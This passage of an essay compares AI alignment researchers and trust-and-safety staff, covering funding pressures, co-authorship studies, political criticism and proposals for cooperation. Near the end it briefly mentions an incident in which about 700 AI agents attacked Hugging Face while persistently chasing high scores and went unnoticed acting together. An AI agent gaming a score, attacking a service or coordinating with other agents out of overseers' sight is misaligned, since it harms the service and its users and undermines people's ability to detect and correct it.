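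Applicants may then describe their work in the funders' terms without believing what they write. Funders would have trouble telling which applicants agreed with them, and applicants would have a reason to resent the funders. New donors might solve this, or they might create a second community that rarely meets the first.

The post is one insider's impression, and it is about people with long experience in industry or government, not trust-and-safety staff in particular. Grants matter less to trust-and-safety staff at AI companies, whose salaries come from their employers. Funders would influence them mostly if they left to do independent research. For example, a former TikTok analyst who wanted to study how scammers use chatbots might have to explain to funders why this matters for human survival.

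### Who publishes with whom

The best figures on separation between research communities are for AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by its keywords and looked at who had written papers together. In their main analysis of 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

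*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports in its published summary that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the fields. In the detailed results, which give a figure for authors instead of papers, Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers.

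The figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, so the concentration is weak evidence that the connection between these two fields is especially fragile. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence of separation.

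Even so, the fields overlap. Just over half of the 4,564 authors counted as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both. People also tend to write with others who study the same subject, so publishing separately doesn't prove that the two groups distrust each other.

The study doesn't cover trust-and-safety staff or hiring. At most, it suggests that people who all want to make AI less harmful may still work in separate circles when they have different conferences and funders. It doesn't show whether this also happens inside a company, where an analyst and a researcher may share an office but have no reason to write a paper together.

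### Critics who see one group of censors

Some political critics don't distinguish between the two occupations. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares the AI safety field to the "censorship industry" that the foundation believes once controlled social media, and warns that some of the same people are moving into AI. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who proposed restrictions on Donald Trump's Facebook account in 2021 and later advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules. A few careers like this don't show that the fields have merged, and most alignment research has nothing to do with political speech.

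The criticism could still drive the groups apart. Techdirt observes that the public tends to see trust-and-safety staff as "either censorial scolds or corporate lackeys". An alignment researcher who fears a backlash, as Christiano did, has a reason to keep their distance, even if they think trust-and-safety staff do useful work.

### Proposals for cooperation

Some proposals would have the two groups share practical knowledge. eTrade for all's *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety* points out that AI teams working on datasets may not know the established procedures for handling illegal content. A researcher who comes across abuse images in training data needs to know immediately whom to tell, and a child-safety analyst could explain this in an hour. In return, researchers could show analysts how a change in training might have caused a new pattern of complaints.

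Vykhrest wants companies to bring subject specialists into their development teams instead of only having them test finished models. ChatGPT handled difficult mental-health conversations better after OpenAI worked with clinicians, which offers some support for this idea. But OpenAI measured the improvement against its own guides and did not compare it with what its researchers could have achieved alone. Clinicians are also not trust-and-safety staff.

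People might find it easier to agree on problems than on beliefs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with these problems and expect that doing so will bring the communities closer. They didn't test this, which they say would require anthropological or sociological research.

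Roytburg and Miller suggest joint benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. They also want conferences to require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This rule would increase the number of joint papers, but it would not necessarily make the co-authors trust each other.

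A reader of the acculturation post who had worked at an international organisation suggested an easier option, in which people from different professions discuss how one specific proposal would fare inside a real institution. An AI company could do this with an incident. Alignment researchers might ask why the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued high scores so persistently. Threat investigators, who are used to finding networks of coordinated accounts, might ask why nobody noticed 700 agents acting together.

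None of these proposals seems to have been tested on the two groups. A company could start by giving records of several past incidents to some teams from one department and others from both. Outside experts who did not know who was on each team would then judge which teams had found more of the causes and suggested more practical remedies. The company could also ask participants before and after whether they would seek the other department's advice, to find out whether working together had made them trust each other more.
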